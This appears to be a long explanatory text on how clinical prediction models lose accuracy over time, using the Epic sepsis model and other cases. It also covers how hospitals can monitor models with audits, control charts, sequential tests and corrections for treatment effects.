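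Even subtle changes in data can make a model less accurate. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) lists common causes of lost accuracy in hospitals, and its *Supplement* gives documented cases. In one, a model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the data-management software MetaVision replaced CareVue and recorded the same measurements slightly differently. After researchers changed how they prepared the inputs, the model worked with both.

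A change in diagnosis codes can also make a model less accurate. In October 2015, American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, which changed the code for type 2 diabetes, for example, from 250.00 to E11.9. Yang, Karstens and colleagues studied the effect in *AI Gone Astray*, using records of about 50,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. They trained models on patients from 2008–2010 to predict sepsis six hours ahead and tested them on later patients. Some models used inputs, including diagnosis codes, like those of a commercial sepsis model from Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software. Others used only vital signs and age, like a model from the company Dascena. The table gives AUROC for five of these models.

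| Model and inputs | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Epic-style inputs | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Same, without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Logistic regression, Epic-style inputs | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Same, without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |
| Neural network, vital signs and age | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |

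The first network had met only ninth-edition codes in training, and after the switch it fell nearly to chance. Without the codes it lost 0.045 instead of 0.204. It had hardly needed them anyway: when the researchers trained and tested on all years mixed together, the network scored 0.787 with the codes and 0.783 without. But the codes can't be the whole explanation, because the logistic regression lost about 0.08 either way. (All of these are replicas. Neither company's own model is public, so the table doesn't measure how those products aged.)

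### New equipment and new patients

A new laboratory test can change what a result means. Troponin is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. Older troponin tests came back positive almost only after a heart attack, but newer, more sensitive ones also come back positive in other conditions. A model trained on results from the older tests will treat a detectable level as stronger evidence of a heart attack than it now is.

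Breast-screening software is vulnerable to changes in X-ray machines and their settings because it analyses images that the machines have already processed. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, warn that it may work less well on images from machines with different settings. A software update may also alter how images from the same machine look, according to *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran one commercial product on 22,673 examinations from three devices in a Swiss screening programme. They found that its performance differed considerably between devices, but the study included only 130 cancers, so the sensitivity for each device must be a rough estimate.

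Testing on a large set of past images doesn't remove the problem. Google's breast-screening system did well on 115,973 mammograms from five British screening services. But when its developers ran it at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they found a shift in the data that required a new threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. An equipment change usually shows up as a sudden, lasting change in the average score at one site or on one machine, starting on the day of installation, while scores elsewhere stay level.

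A model's patient population can also change, for example when a city hospital acquires rural practices. Finlayson and colleagues cite a model for rheumatoid arthritis with an AUROC of 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public hospital that serves mostly poorer patients. A cataract system was more than 98% accurate in a pilot study but less than 89% accurate in a trial across several Chinese hospitals. With a new population, the mix of ages, diagnoses or wards changes first. If the team then breaks the results down by group, the model should be about as accurate as before for the groups it already served.

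### Changed definitions and recording habits

Sometimes the way people record diagnoses changes while the patients and equipment stay the same. After the American public insurer Medicare introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, and the reported death rate among sepsis patients fell. Sepsis itself can't have become that much more common so quickly, so hospitals had presumably begun to record milder cases. A model trained on the old codes would now appear to miss many patients, and one retrained on the new codes would learn to recognise a milder condition. In the data, this kind of change appears as a jump in the share of positive labels while vital signs and laboratory results stay the same.

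A model can also become less accurate when doctors change how they order tests. In a study that Finlayson and colleagues cite, the time a doctor ordered a test was more important to a predictive model than the result for up to 86% of laboratory tests. This makes sense if doctors order certain tests at odd hours when they are worried about a patient. But if the hospital adds such a test to a standard bundle for every admission, the order no longer signals worry, and risk scores rise for patients who are no sicker.

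Something similar happened at the Boston hospital. The definition of sepsis that Yang and colleagues used depends partly on when doctors take samples to look for infection. By 2017–2019, doctors were taking fewer samples in the first ten hours of intensive care, and the average recorded onset of sepsis had risen from 9 hours to 12. The change in sampling could have delayed the recorded onset even if the disease developed as quickly as before. It may also account for some of the decline that remained after the researchers removed the diagnosis codes.

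### A changed environment and people who adapt

New treatments change how a patient's measurements relate to later outcomes. Predictions of heart disease in England became miscalibrated over time, probably because more people took statins, which lower cholesterol. This kind of drift is slow. The gap between predicted and observed risk widens, often with little change in AUROC, as happened with the heart-surgery model EuroSCORE. A sudden event can also make a model fail if it relies on a regular pattern. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from web searches, relied too heavily on seasonal patterns and completely missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic.

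People also change their behavior in response to the system. Criminals who find that a bank blocks large transfers will try several small ones. In breast screening, some studies found that radiologists detected fewer cancers when they used computer-aided detection, apparently because they relied on it too much. Screening could get worse in this way even if the software stayed as accurate as when it was introduced.

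An alert that helps patients can appear less accurate as a result. Suppose nurses respond to the invented alert's 400 true alerts and prevent the condition in 100 of those patients. Those 100 will be recorded as false alerts, so the measured positive predictive value drops from about 30% to 22% and the measured sensitivity from 80% to 75%, although the patients are better off. An alert can also make itself appear more accurate than it is. If it prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the hospital defines sepsis by those orders, some patients will be recorded as sepsis cases because of the alert.

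### What a rise in alerts can mean

Suppose that one of these changes, perhaps a new analyser that reads slightly high, lowers the alert's specificity from 90% to 80%. For simplicity, sensitivity stays at 80% and 5% of the 10,000 patients still have the condition. False alerts double from 950 to 1,900 while true alerts stay at 400, so the monthly total rises from 1,350 to 2,300 and positive predictive value falls to about 17%. If each alert takes ten minutes to answer, nurses spend 383 hours a month on alerts, up from 225, and find no additional cases.

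The cause can't be identified from the total alone. With sensitivity and specificity unchanged, alerts would also reach 2,300 if the share of patients with the condition rose from 5% to about 18.6%. About 1,486 of the alerts would then be true, a positive predictive value of 65%, and the hospital would need the alert more than before. To tell these situations apart, someone has to find out how many flagged patients have the condition. Nobody has published that number for the best-known case of drift in a hospital.

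### The Epic sepsis model in April 2020

Epic Systems released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient's risk of developing sepsis in the next six hours from 0 to 100. The University of Michigan's hospital sent an alert when an inpatient's score reached 6. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital turned the alerts off. Nurses had reported that alerts had risen to levels that felt "untenable", according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

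*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, whose authors include the committee chair at the time of the decision, gives the cause as a change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Before the pandemic, a fever in an inpatient was a fairly good reason to suspect a bacterial infection, which can lead to sepsis. In April 2020, many of the feverish patients had COVID-19 instead. The same temperature no longer indicated the same risk of bacterial sepsis, so this would be concept drift.

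The evidence for this explanation is weaker than its fame suggests. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, as the hospitals cancelled elective surgery, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, and reached 1,504 two weeks later. The cancellations alone can't explain this. Even if none of the absent patients would have set off an alert, there would still have been 953 alerts a day, and the share of patients with an alert would have risen from 9% to 14%, not to the observed 21%.

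The new patients must therefore have set off many more alerts than the ones they replaced, but the study didn't measure whether those alerts were right. Some probably identified seriously ill patients, since more than a quarter of patients in hospital with COVID-19 during the first wave went to intensive care or died. But hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert for bacterial infections. Switching off the alerts seems reasonable whether or not they were right, because an alert that overwhelms nurses and prompts the wrong treatment is of little use even if the patient is very ill.

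Another Epic model kept its accuracy better in the same hospital. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes tests of the company's deterioration index, which predicts unplanned transfer to intensive care or death. At Michigan, its AUROC was 0.80 among both 607 patients with COVID-19 and 21,740 patients without it, though a separate test on 500 COVID-19 patients elsewhere gave only 0.63. A pandemic evidently doesn't make every model less accurate, and predicting general decline may depend less on which infection caused it.

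### Poor results before the pandemic

People often confuse this story with a separate finding about the same sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan from 2018 and 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, far below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. According to a summary by NHLBI, the American government's heart, lung and blood institute, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis (67%), although it sent alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations. Only about 12% of those alerts were correct.

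These data come from before COVID-19, so the pandemic can't have caused the result. The study also doesn't show that the model had once worked well at Michigan and then declined. Much of the gap seems to come from how sepsis was defined in the reference labels. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which his team considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, a form of leakage that may have inflated the accuracy measured in Epic's own tests.

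Patel and colleagues found similar performance at other hospitals when they pooled results for the first version from 11 sites. The average AUROC was 0.65, with individual sites between 0.54 and 0.72. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Patel and colleagues list drift, overfitting and differences between populations as possible reasons why Epic's tools fall short of the company's figures, but their averages can't show how much each contributes. A hospital that had recorded a proper baseline in 2019 would have known that its alert was already weak before the virus arrived.

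### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency-department encounters at four American health systems. All four had used the first version for live alerts until the new one replaced it, so Michigan must have switched it back on sometime after April 2020. To compare the health systems fairly, the researchers set each one's threshold to give a sensitivity of 60%.

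| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the first at every site. On the same patients, the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. But 74% to 87% of the new version's alerts were false. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but not the best positive predictive value, because so few of its patients had sepsis. The thresholds differ so much that a hospital shouldn't copy another's. Emory's threshold of 37 would presumably have missed many of the patients Michigan caught at 14.

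The 60% figure leaves out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before having a blood count, without which the model gives no reliable score in that hour. These patients were 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of all cases there. The results could also be too favourable, because staff saw the alerts and may have responded by ordering the cultures and antibiotics that the study used to define sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

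More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second. The study gives the second group a baseline, but it can't show how the new version's accuracy will change over time, because the data come from the period just after each system installed it.

### How often and how fast models decay

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, report that models degraded in 91% of 128 cases, each of which combined one of four standard types of model with one of 32 datasets. The figure is therefore not an estimate of the share of deployed systems that degrade. Every model predicted a number, such as tomorrow's temperature. Fifteen of the datasets recorded flight delays at different airports, 11 recorded share prices, four came from outpatient clinics and two came from weather records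 in Basel.

For each combination, the researchers simulated 20,000 releases. They trained a model on one year of data ending at a random date $t_0$ and tested it on data from $dT$ days later. Then they divided the later error by the error at release:

$$E_{rel}(dT)=\frac{MSE(t_0+dT)}{MSE(t_0)}$$

MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predictions and true values. A ratio of 1 means no loss of accuracy, and a ratio of 2 means the mean squared error has doubled, so the typical error has grown by about 41%. The researchers use 2 as the limit for an accurate model in one part of the paper, but they give no numerical limit for counting a combination among the 91%. The 91% figure therefore shows that some form of degradation was common, but not how severe it was.

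The researchers excluded datasets with abrupt changes and kept only models that predicted well at the start, so the results can't be explained by such changes or by models that never worked. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year, while a simple linear model stayed accurate. The researchers conclude that drift in the data can't fully explain ageing and that the choice of model matters too.

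The second half of that conclusion is convincing, but ordinary growth in the data may explain more than they acknowledge. A random forest, one of the four model types, averages answers from its training data, so it can't predict a share price above the highest in that data. If the price climbs steadily from 100 to 150, the forest's error will grow without any abrupt change. Share prices make up a third of the datasets, and 11 American shares tend to rise and fall together, so they provide much less evidence than 11 independent datasets would. None of the models makes a yes-or-no decision like the hospital alert.

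Accuracy decayed much less in some settings. Some of the clinic and weather models in the same study kept almost the same error for several years. The vital-signs network in Boston lost only 0.016 of AUROC in about a decade. At Michigan, a later test of the deterioration index on 44,202 admissions gave 0.83, slightly higher than before, though on different patients. The sepsis model from the first section got only slightly worse, while the network with diagnosis codes fell almost to chance on data from the same Boston database. The size of the loss thus depended on the inputs and the type of model, even for patients from one hospital over the same years.

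How fast accuracy falls also depends on the cause. A change of units or codes takes effect the day someone makes it, the sepsis alerts multiplied within three weeks, and EuroSCORE's predictions drifted away from actual mortality over a decade. Researchers are probably more likely to write up a dramatic failure than a model that kept working. No study cited here followed a representative sample of deployed systems over time, so a hospital or bank cannot use these studies to estimate how fast its own model will lose accuracy.

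## Measuring performance when outcomes become known

A hospital therefore has to measure for itself whether its model is still accurate. This is easiest when the hospital eventually learns the correct answer. With the invented alert, for example, staff usually know within a few days whether a patient had the condition. Even then, the figures are easy to misread, and most of the decisions that prevent misreading are made before the model is released.

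### What to settle before release

The choice of measures should depend on the harm each kind of error does. A missed case delays treatment and a false alert takes ten minutes of a nurse's time, so the hospital needs to measure sensitivity and positive predictive value. It also needs to measure calibration if doctors read the predicted probability itself. AUROC is worth recording alongside these measures.

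The baseline should come from the hospital's own patients, preferably from a silent period when the system computes scores but clinicians don't see them. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes such a period for the second version of Epic's sepsis model at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system. The model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes for five and a half months in 2024. The researchers calculated AUROC for each week and found no drift. A silent period also shows how much the figures vary when nothing is wrong, which the team needs to know before setting alarm limits.

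Next, the team decides how it will get reference labels. Following up alerts shows which ones were false, but it can't reveal missed cases, because those patients never set off an alert. To measure sensitivity, reviewers have to examine a random sample that includes unflagged patients, ideally without knowing whom the system flagged. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests something similar for software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist: radiologists would read a random selection of the images that the software had called normal. Waiting for staff to report errors probably won't be enough, since they seldom report problems with medical devices. (A bank can fill the same gap by approving a small random share of the loans its model would reject, and accepting the losses.)

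*Artificial intelligence in medicine* recommends more frequent audits for tools that pose more risk. The interval between audits also depends on how soon outcomes become known. For example, nobody can score a prediction of readmission within 30 days until the 30 days are over. Technical checks can run more often than accuracy checks. The radiology group in *State of the AI* checks for failures of its own algorithms every day and for slower trends every week.

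The team should also state in advance how large a drop it will tolerate. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, put this as a choice between two hypotheses:

$$H_0:\ M_0-M_1\le\tau \qquad\qquad H_1:\ M_0-M_1>\tau$$

Here $M_0$ is the performance at baseline, $M_1$ is the performance now, and $\tau$ is the largest acceptable drop. Without $\tau$, a busy hospital will eventually get an alarm about a drop too small to matter. The invented alert goes off about 16,200 times a year, so a year's data would make a fall in positive predictive value from 30% to 29% statistically significant, even though nurses would not notice it.

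Finally, the team lists the sites and patient groups for which it will calculate separate results, because an overall figure can hide weaker performance within groups. In Dutta and colleagues' data, under one definition of sepsis, the model's overall AUROC was 0.85, but it was 0.69 among patients admitted through the emergency department and 0.67 among those admitted directly. The overall figure was higher because 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Almost none of those patients had sepsis, and they were easy to rank below the patients who did. If fewer people came in with minor complaints, the overall AUROC would probably fall even if the model worked as well as before on every ward.

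A model's performance can vary as much with patients' age as with their route of admission. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the same Epic model, without local retraining, at three Boston-area hospitals in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). At a single threshold, the model detected 67% of sepsis cases among patients over 69 but 35% among those under 34. Its specificity was 68% in the older group and 99% in the younger.

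### How many patients to audit

Suppose the hospital wants to know the alert's sensitivity to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the true value $p$ is about 80% and $d$ is the margin of error, the number of true cases it needs is

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}=\frac{3.84\times 0.8\times 0.2}{0.05^2}\approx 246$$

Only 5% of patients have the condition, so reviewers would have to audit about 4,920 randomly chosen patients to find 246 cases. A smaller audit would give a much wider margin of error.

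| Patients audited | Expected true cases | Margin of error for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 25 | about 16 points |
| 1,000 | 50 | about 11 points |
| 2,000 | 100 | about 8 points |
| 4,920 | 246 | about 5 points |

If an audit of 500 patients found that the alert had caught 20 of 25 cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 61% to 91%. Even with an audit that large, the hospital couldn't tell whether the alert was working well or had started to miss a third of cases.

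If the nurses' records already show which alerts were true, reviewers can audit only unflagged patients, but they still need to review about 3,600 of them. The reduction is modest because most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 missed cases scattered among 8,650 unflagged patients. Reviewers can reduce the sample more by drawing heavily from patients who scored just below the threshold, where most missed cases probably lie, and weighting the results to match the full population.

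Positive predictive value takes much less work to measure. Estimating it to within 5 points takes about 320 alerts, roughly what the hospital gets in a week. It makes sense to check it weekly and to accumulate audited patients for sensitivity over several months, though a loss of sensitivity may then be months old before anyone can confirm it. Small groups need even longer, since a group with 20 true cases a month would take about a year to produce the 246 needed, even if reviewers read every record.

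### Control charts and cumulative sums

A model's measured performance varies from week to week even when nothing has changed. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend control charts, which factories and hospitals have long used to separate ordinary variation from a real change. The simplest kind, a Shewhart chart, plots a measure over time and draws limits around its normal range. A point outside the limits is a reason to investigate.

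The invented alert goes off about 310 times a week, and at baseline about 30% of alerts are true. By chance alone, the weekly percentage has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30\times 0.70}{310}}\approx 0.026$$

or 2.6 points. Limits usually lie three standard deviations from the baseline, so the lower limit is about 22.2%. If positive predictive value fell to 14%, as it did when prevalence dropped in the earlier example, the chart would almost certainly show it in the first week. A fall to 25% is harder to spot. Any single week then has only about a one-in-eight chance of landing below 22.2%, so the hospital would wait about eight weeks on average.

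A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, finds small lasting changes sooner because it adds up the evidence from successive weeks. To detect a fall from 30% to 25%, the analyst keeps a running sum of how far each week's figure falls below the midpoint, 27.5%. Weeks above 27.5% reduce the sum, but never below zero. In this example, the alarm sounds when the sum passes 7 percentage points.

| Week | Alerts that were true | Shortfall below 27.5% | Running sum |
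|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | −3.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 26% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 24% | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 25% | 2.5 | 7.5 (alarm) |

None of these weeks comes near the Shewhart limit. On average, this CUSUM would take about three and a half weeks to detect a fall to 25%, less than half as long as the Shewhart chart, and it would raise false alarms slightly less often. The Shewhart chart is still useful for detecting sudden large failures, and a hospital can easily run both.

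Some ordinary variation follows a pattern, such as more influenza in winter, and may give the hospital the same false alarm every January. To avoid this, Feng and colleagues suggest predicting the value for each period from its known causes and charting the difference between the predicted and observed values.

### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

A test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it. If the hospital tests each week's new data separately for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{52}$, or 93%. Staff who have investigated several false alarms will be slow to respond to a real alarm.

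One simple correction divides the allowed chance of a false alarm over the whole year among the weeks. Spreading 5% over 52 weeks leaves about 0.1% per week, which is close to the chance of a false alarm on one side of a three-standard-deviation limit. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, similarly set the limits of their cumulative-sum charts so that the chance of any false alarm over 4,000 successive patients was 10%.

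Other sequential tests stay valid however often anyone looks. The analyst starts with the number 1, multiplies it by 25/30 after every true alert and by 75/70 after every false one. These factors compare how likely each result is if positive predictive value is 25% with how likely it is at 30%. As long as the real value is still 30%, the average factor is

$$0.30\times\frac{25}{30}+0.70\times\frac{75}{70}=1$$

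so the number has no tendency to grow on average. It follows that the chance of its ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, even if someone checks after every alert. If the value had fallen to 25% on the day the test began, the number would typically reach 20 after about 490 alerts, in less than two weeks.

Good results drive the sequential test's statistic towards zero, so after a good year it would take about another year of bad results to bring it back. A CUSUM avoids this by not letting its statistic fall below a floor, but it will eventually give a false alarm. A compromise is to restart the sequential test every few months and give each run a share of the total false-alarm allowance.

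The same problem arises when a hospital has many charts. Ten wards, with five patient groups on each and three measures per group, need 150 charts. If each chart has a 0.135% chance of a false alarm per week, the hospital will get one about every five weeks on average. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that limit the share of false alarms among all alarms, which is less strict than trying to prevent every false alarm. A hospital could also chart only the groups where a decline would do the most harm.

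### The definition of a case

A chart is only meaningful if everyone keeps using the same definition of the outcome. Dutta and colleagues compared one model's scores for 198,494 hospital encounters with three definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3 is common in research, and the hospitals had trained the model on it. SEP-1 is the basis of American hospitals' quality reports. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed the third definition, the Adult Sepsis Event, to track sepsis across populations. The positive predictive values below are for thresholds chosen to balance sensitivity and specificity.

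| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

If a hospital switched its definition of sepsis from the Adult Sepsis Event to SEP-1, the model's AUROC would rise from 0.85 to 0.94 without any change in the model or the patients. This increase is larger than many of the declines that monitoring is supposed to find. SEP-1 gives the highest AUROC, but Sepsis-3 gives the highest positive predictive value, partly because it counts more patients as having sepsis.

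It also matters whether an alert arrives before doctors notice the problem themselves. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, a common early step when doctors suspect sepsis, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Using the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics as the cut-off made no difference. A hospital that wants early warning should choose a cut-off that matches what its doctors do first.

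### Counting patients or predictions

A system that rescores patients every 15 minutes produces 96 scores per patient per day, which analysts can summarise in different ways. Tuttle and colleagues applied two methods to the same 31,951 hospitalisations, 1,049 of which involved sepsis.

In the patient-level analysis, each hospitalisation counted once. The researchers used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86 and the positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

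The prediction-level analysis covered each stay hour by hour, beginning two hours after admission. At each hour, it compared the highest score from the previous two hours with whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUROC was now 0.62 and the positive predictive value 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals mute further alerts for a time after each one to spare their staff repeated interruptions, but an early false alert can then silence a later correct one. When the analysis also simulated muting alerts for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53, hardly better than chance.

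The patient-level method overstates the model's performance. If a patient sets off five false alerts on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, the method doesn't count the Monday alerts. Patients without sepsis also stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so they had less time to set off a false alert.

The size of the gap is less certain. Dutta and colleagues found a prediction-level AUROC of 0.84 over eight hours, only 0.05 below their patient-level figure, but their model was trained locally. Tuttle and colleagues averaged AUROCs calculated separately for each hour of the stay, which may have lowered their result by removing easy comparisons between new arrivals and long-stay patients. Their study is also a preprint from a single hospital group.

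The patient-level count shows how many sepsis patients got a warning in time, while the prediction-level count is closer to what nurses experience. But a hospital that records one at baseline and the other a year later could mistake the difference for a large drop in accuracy. The baseline record therefore has to state the definition of a case, the unit of counting, the time window and any muting rule.

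### When the alert changes the outcome

An alert that helps patients can appear less accurate than it is, and the size of the error depends on how well the treatment works. Suppose that 100 patients would deteriorate if nobody intervened, and the alert flags 80 of them, a sensitivity of 80%. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 40 of them from deteriorating. The hospital's records then show 60 patients who deteriorated, of whom the alert had flagged 40, so its sensitivity appears to be 67%.

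If doctors saved 60 of the 80, the apparent sensitivity would be 50% (20 out of 40), and if they saved all 80, it would be zero. If the baseline came from silent running, the apparent decline would begin as soon as staff could see the alerts. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) warn that a hospital could respond by altering or even abandoning a model that works. In their simulations, when the alert raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was wrong by about 40% of its true value, and the observed positive predictive value by about 65%.

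Leaving out the treated patients doesn't solve the problem, because the patients doctors chose not to treat usually seemed less ill and so don't represent the rest.

### Withholding some alerts

The most reliable way to learn what would have happened without the alert is to withhold it for a random group of patients. The alert can't affect their outcomes, so the hospital can compare those outcomes with the hidden scores. Websites routinely do this with predictions of which advertisements people will click, where withholding a prediction harms nobody.

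Withholding alerts in a hospital may lead to deaths. To measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points, the group without alerts would have to include about 246 patients who deteriorate. The alert would have flagged about 197 of them. If treatment saves half of those flagged, as in the example, the hospital would have let about 98 patients deteriorate whom it could have saved.

In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) conclude that withholding Epic's sepsis scores would be a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent, because the danger is immediate and the patients are too ill to choose freely. They find withholding scores easier to defend for SPARRA, a Scottish score that estimates a person's risk of emergency admission over the next year. Family doctors see that score monthly and weigh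 it alongside much other information, so withholding it is less likely to cause serious harm. Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers differ from other patients, which would bias the results.

However, a hospital that can't measure a model's accuracy may keep using scores that have become wrong, which also harms patients. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) accepts that some settings can't tolerate leaving any patient without a score, but argues that those settings lose much of their ability to respond to drift.

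The objection to withholding the alert also assumes that the alert helps. A random comparison is easier to justify before anyone has shown this, so the best time for one is while a hospital is introducing the system. The hospital can bring the alert to its wards in random order and compare the wards that have it with those still waiting. Researchers in Wales tested an emergency-admission score this way. However, the comparison measures accuracy only at the start, and the hospital can't repeat it later without taking the alert away from someone.

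Pausing the alert for everyone raises the same ethical problem and a practical one. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) note in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* that a hospital may have a team whose job is to deliver the treatment, and it would have to find them other work. Their method still requires a randomised trial, but it makes a trial of a given size more informative by using data from the treated group as well as the untreated one. It reweights treated patients to resemble those who would or wouldn't have had the outcome without treatment.

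### Adjusting for treatment

Instead of withholding alerts, an analyst can estimate how many bad outcomes they prevented. Ansari and colleagues derive formulas for this. In terms of patient counts, the one for sensitivity amounts to

$$\text{sensitivity}=1-\frac{\text{unflagged patients who deteriorated}}{\text{all who deteriorated}+\text{deteriorations prevented}}=1-\frac{20}{60+40}=80\%$$

The hospital can count everything here except the 40 deteriorations prevented. It has to estimate that number from how many more patients received treatment because of the alert and how well the treatment works. An imperfect estimate can still help. An estimate of 20 would give a corrected sensitivity of 75%, and an estimate of 60 would give 83%, both closer to the truth than the uncorrected 67%.

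The estimate still depends on the untestable assumption that the hospital has recorded everything that influences both who gets treated and who deteriorates. The formulas also assume that the model makes one prediction per patient and affects care only through its alerts. A sepsis score that refreshes every 15 minutes on a screen that doctors can read violates both of these assumptions.

Other methods use weights. Suppose doctors treat 80% of flagged patients of a certain kind and leave 20% untreated. The analyst can count each untreated patient five times to stand for the whole group, provided that some flagged patients go untreated and that they are otherwise like the treated ones. Chen and colleagues point out that the first condition fails if the hospital's rule is to treat everyone above the threshold. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports that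 neither condition held in its own data. The problem gets worse as doctors come to trust the alert, because they leave fewer flagged patients untreated.

A fixed threshold also allows a comparison between patients just below it and patients just above it. The two groups are nearly the same, but only the second set off alerts, so the difference in their outcomes estimates the alert's effect. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) develops this approach for models that change over time. The approach doesn't require withholding alerts from anyone, but it assumes that staff can't alter the inputs to push a patient over the threshold. It also measures the effect only near the threshold, and the sickest patients may respond to treatment differently.

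Feng and colleagues (2023) tested several adjusted charts on simulated patients, using a model that predicted the risk of readmission both with and without a follow-up appointment. A chart that ignored the effect of treatment was sometimes the quickest to detect a decline and sometimes among the slowest. The best adjusted chart compared predicted with actual risk separately for patients with and without an appointment, and it needed no weights. But its alarms are harder to interpret, because they may come from a small group for whom the model was never accurate. It also relies on the assumption that doctors' choices depend only on recorded information.

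### Measures that treatment distorts less

Counts of missed cases are less vulnerable to this problem. In the example, 20 unflagged patients deteriorated, and that number would be the same however many flagged patients doctors saved. Ansari and colleagues show more generally that negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who stay free of the outcome, needs no correction if the model affects care only through its alerts. At baseline, the invented hospital has 100 missed cases among 8,650 unflagged patients, or about 12 per 1,000, and it can track that rate without withholding anything. If the rate rose, the hospital would have to find out why, because the alert could be missing a larger share of cases or more patients could have the condition. The rate would also become misleading if staff began to pay less attention to patients because the alert had not flagged them.

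Process measures are even easier to collect. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists the number of alerts, how often staff override them and how long staff take to respond. These figures are available the same day and raise no ethical problems, but none of them measures whether an alert was right. If nurses start to dismiss more alerts, the model may have got worse, or the nurses may be short of time.

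Some hospitals look at death rates instead. Ansari and colleagues object that an accurate model won't lower death rates if doctors ignore it or have no effective treatment, and that deaths can fall for seasonal reasons when the model has had no effect. Death rates and process measures can give the hospital a reason to audit patients sooner than planned, but they can't replace the audit.

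## Detecting changed inputs and estimating accuracy without outcomes

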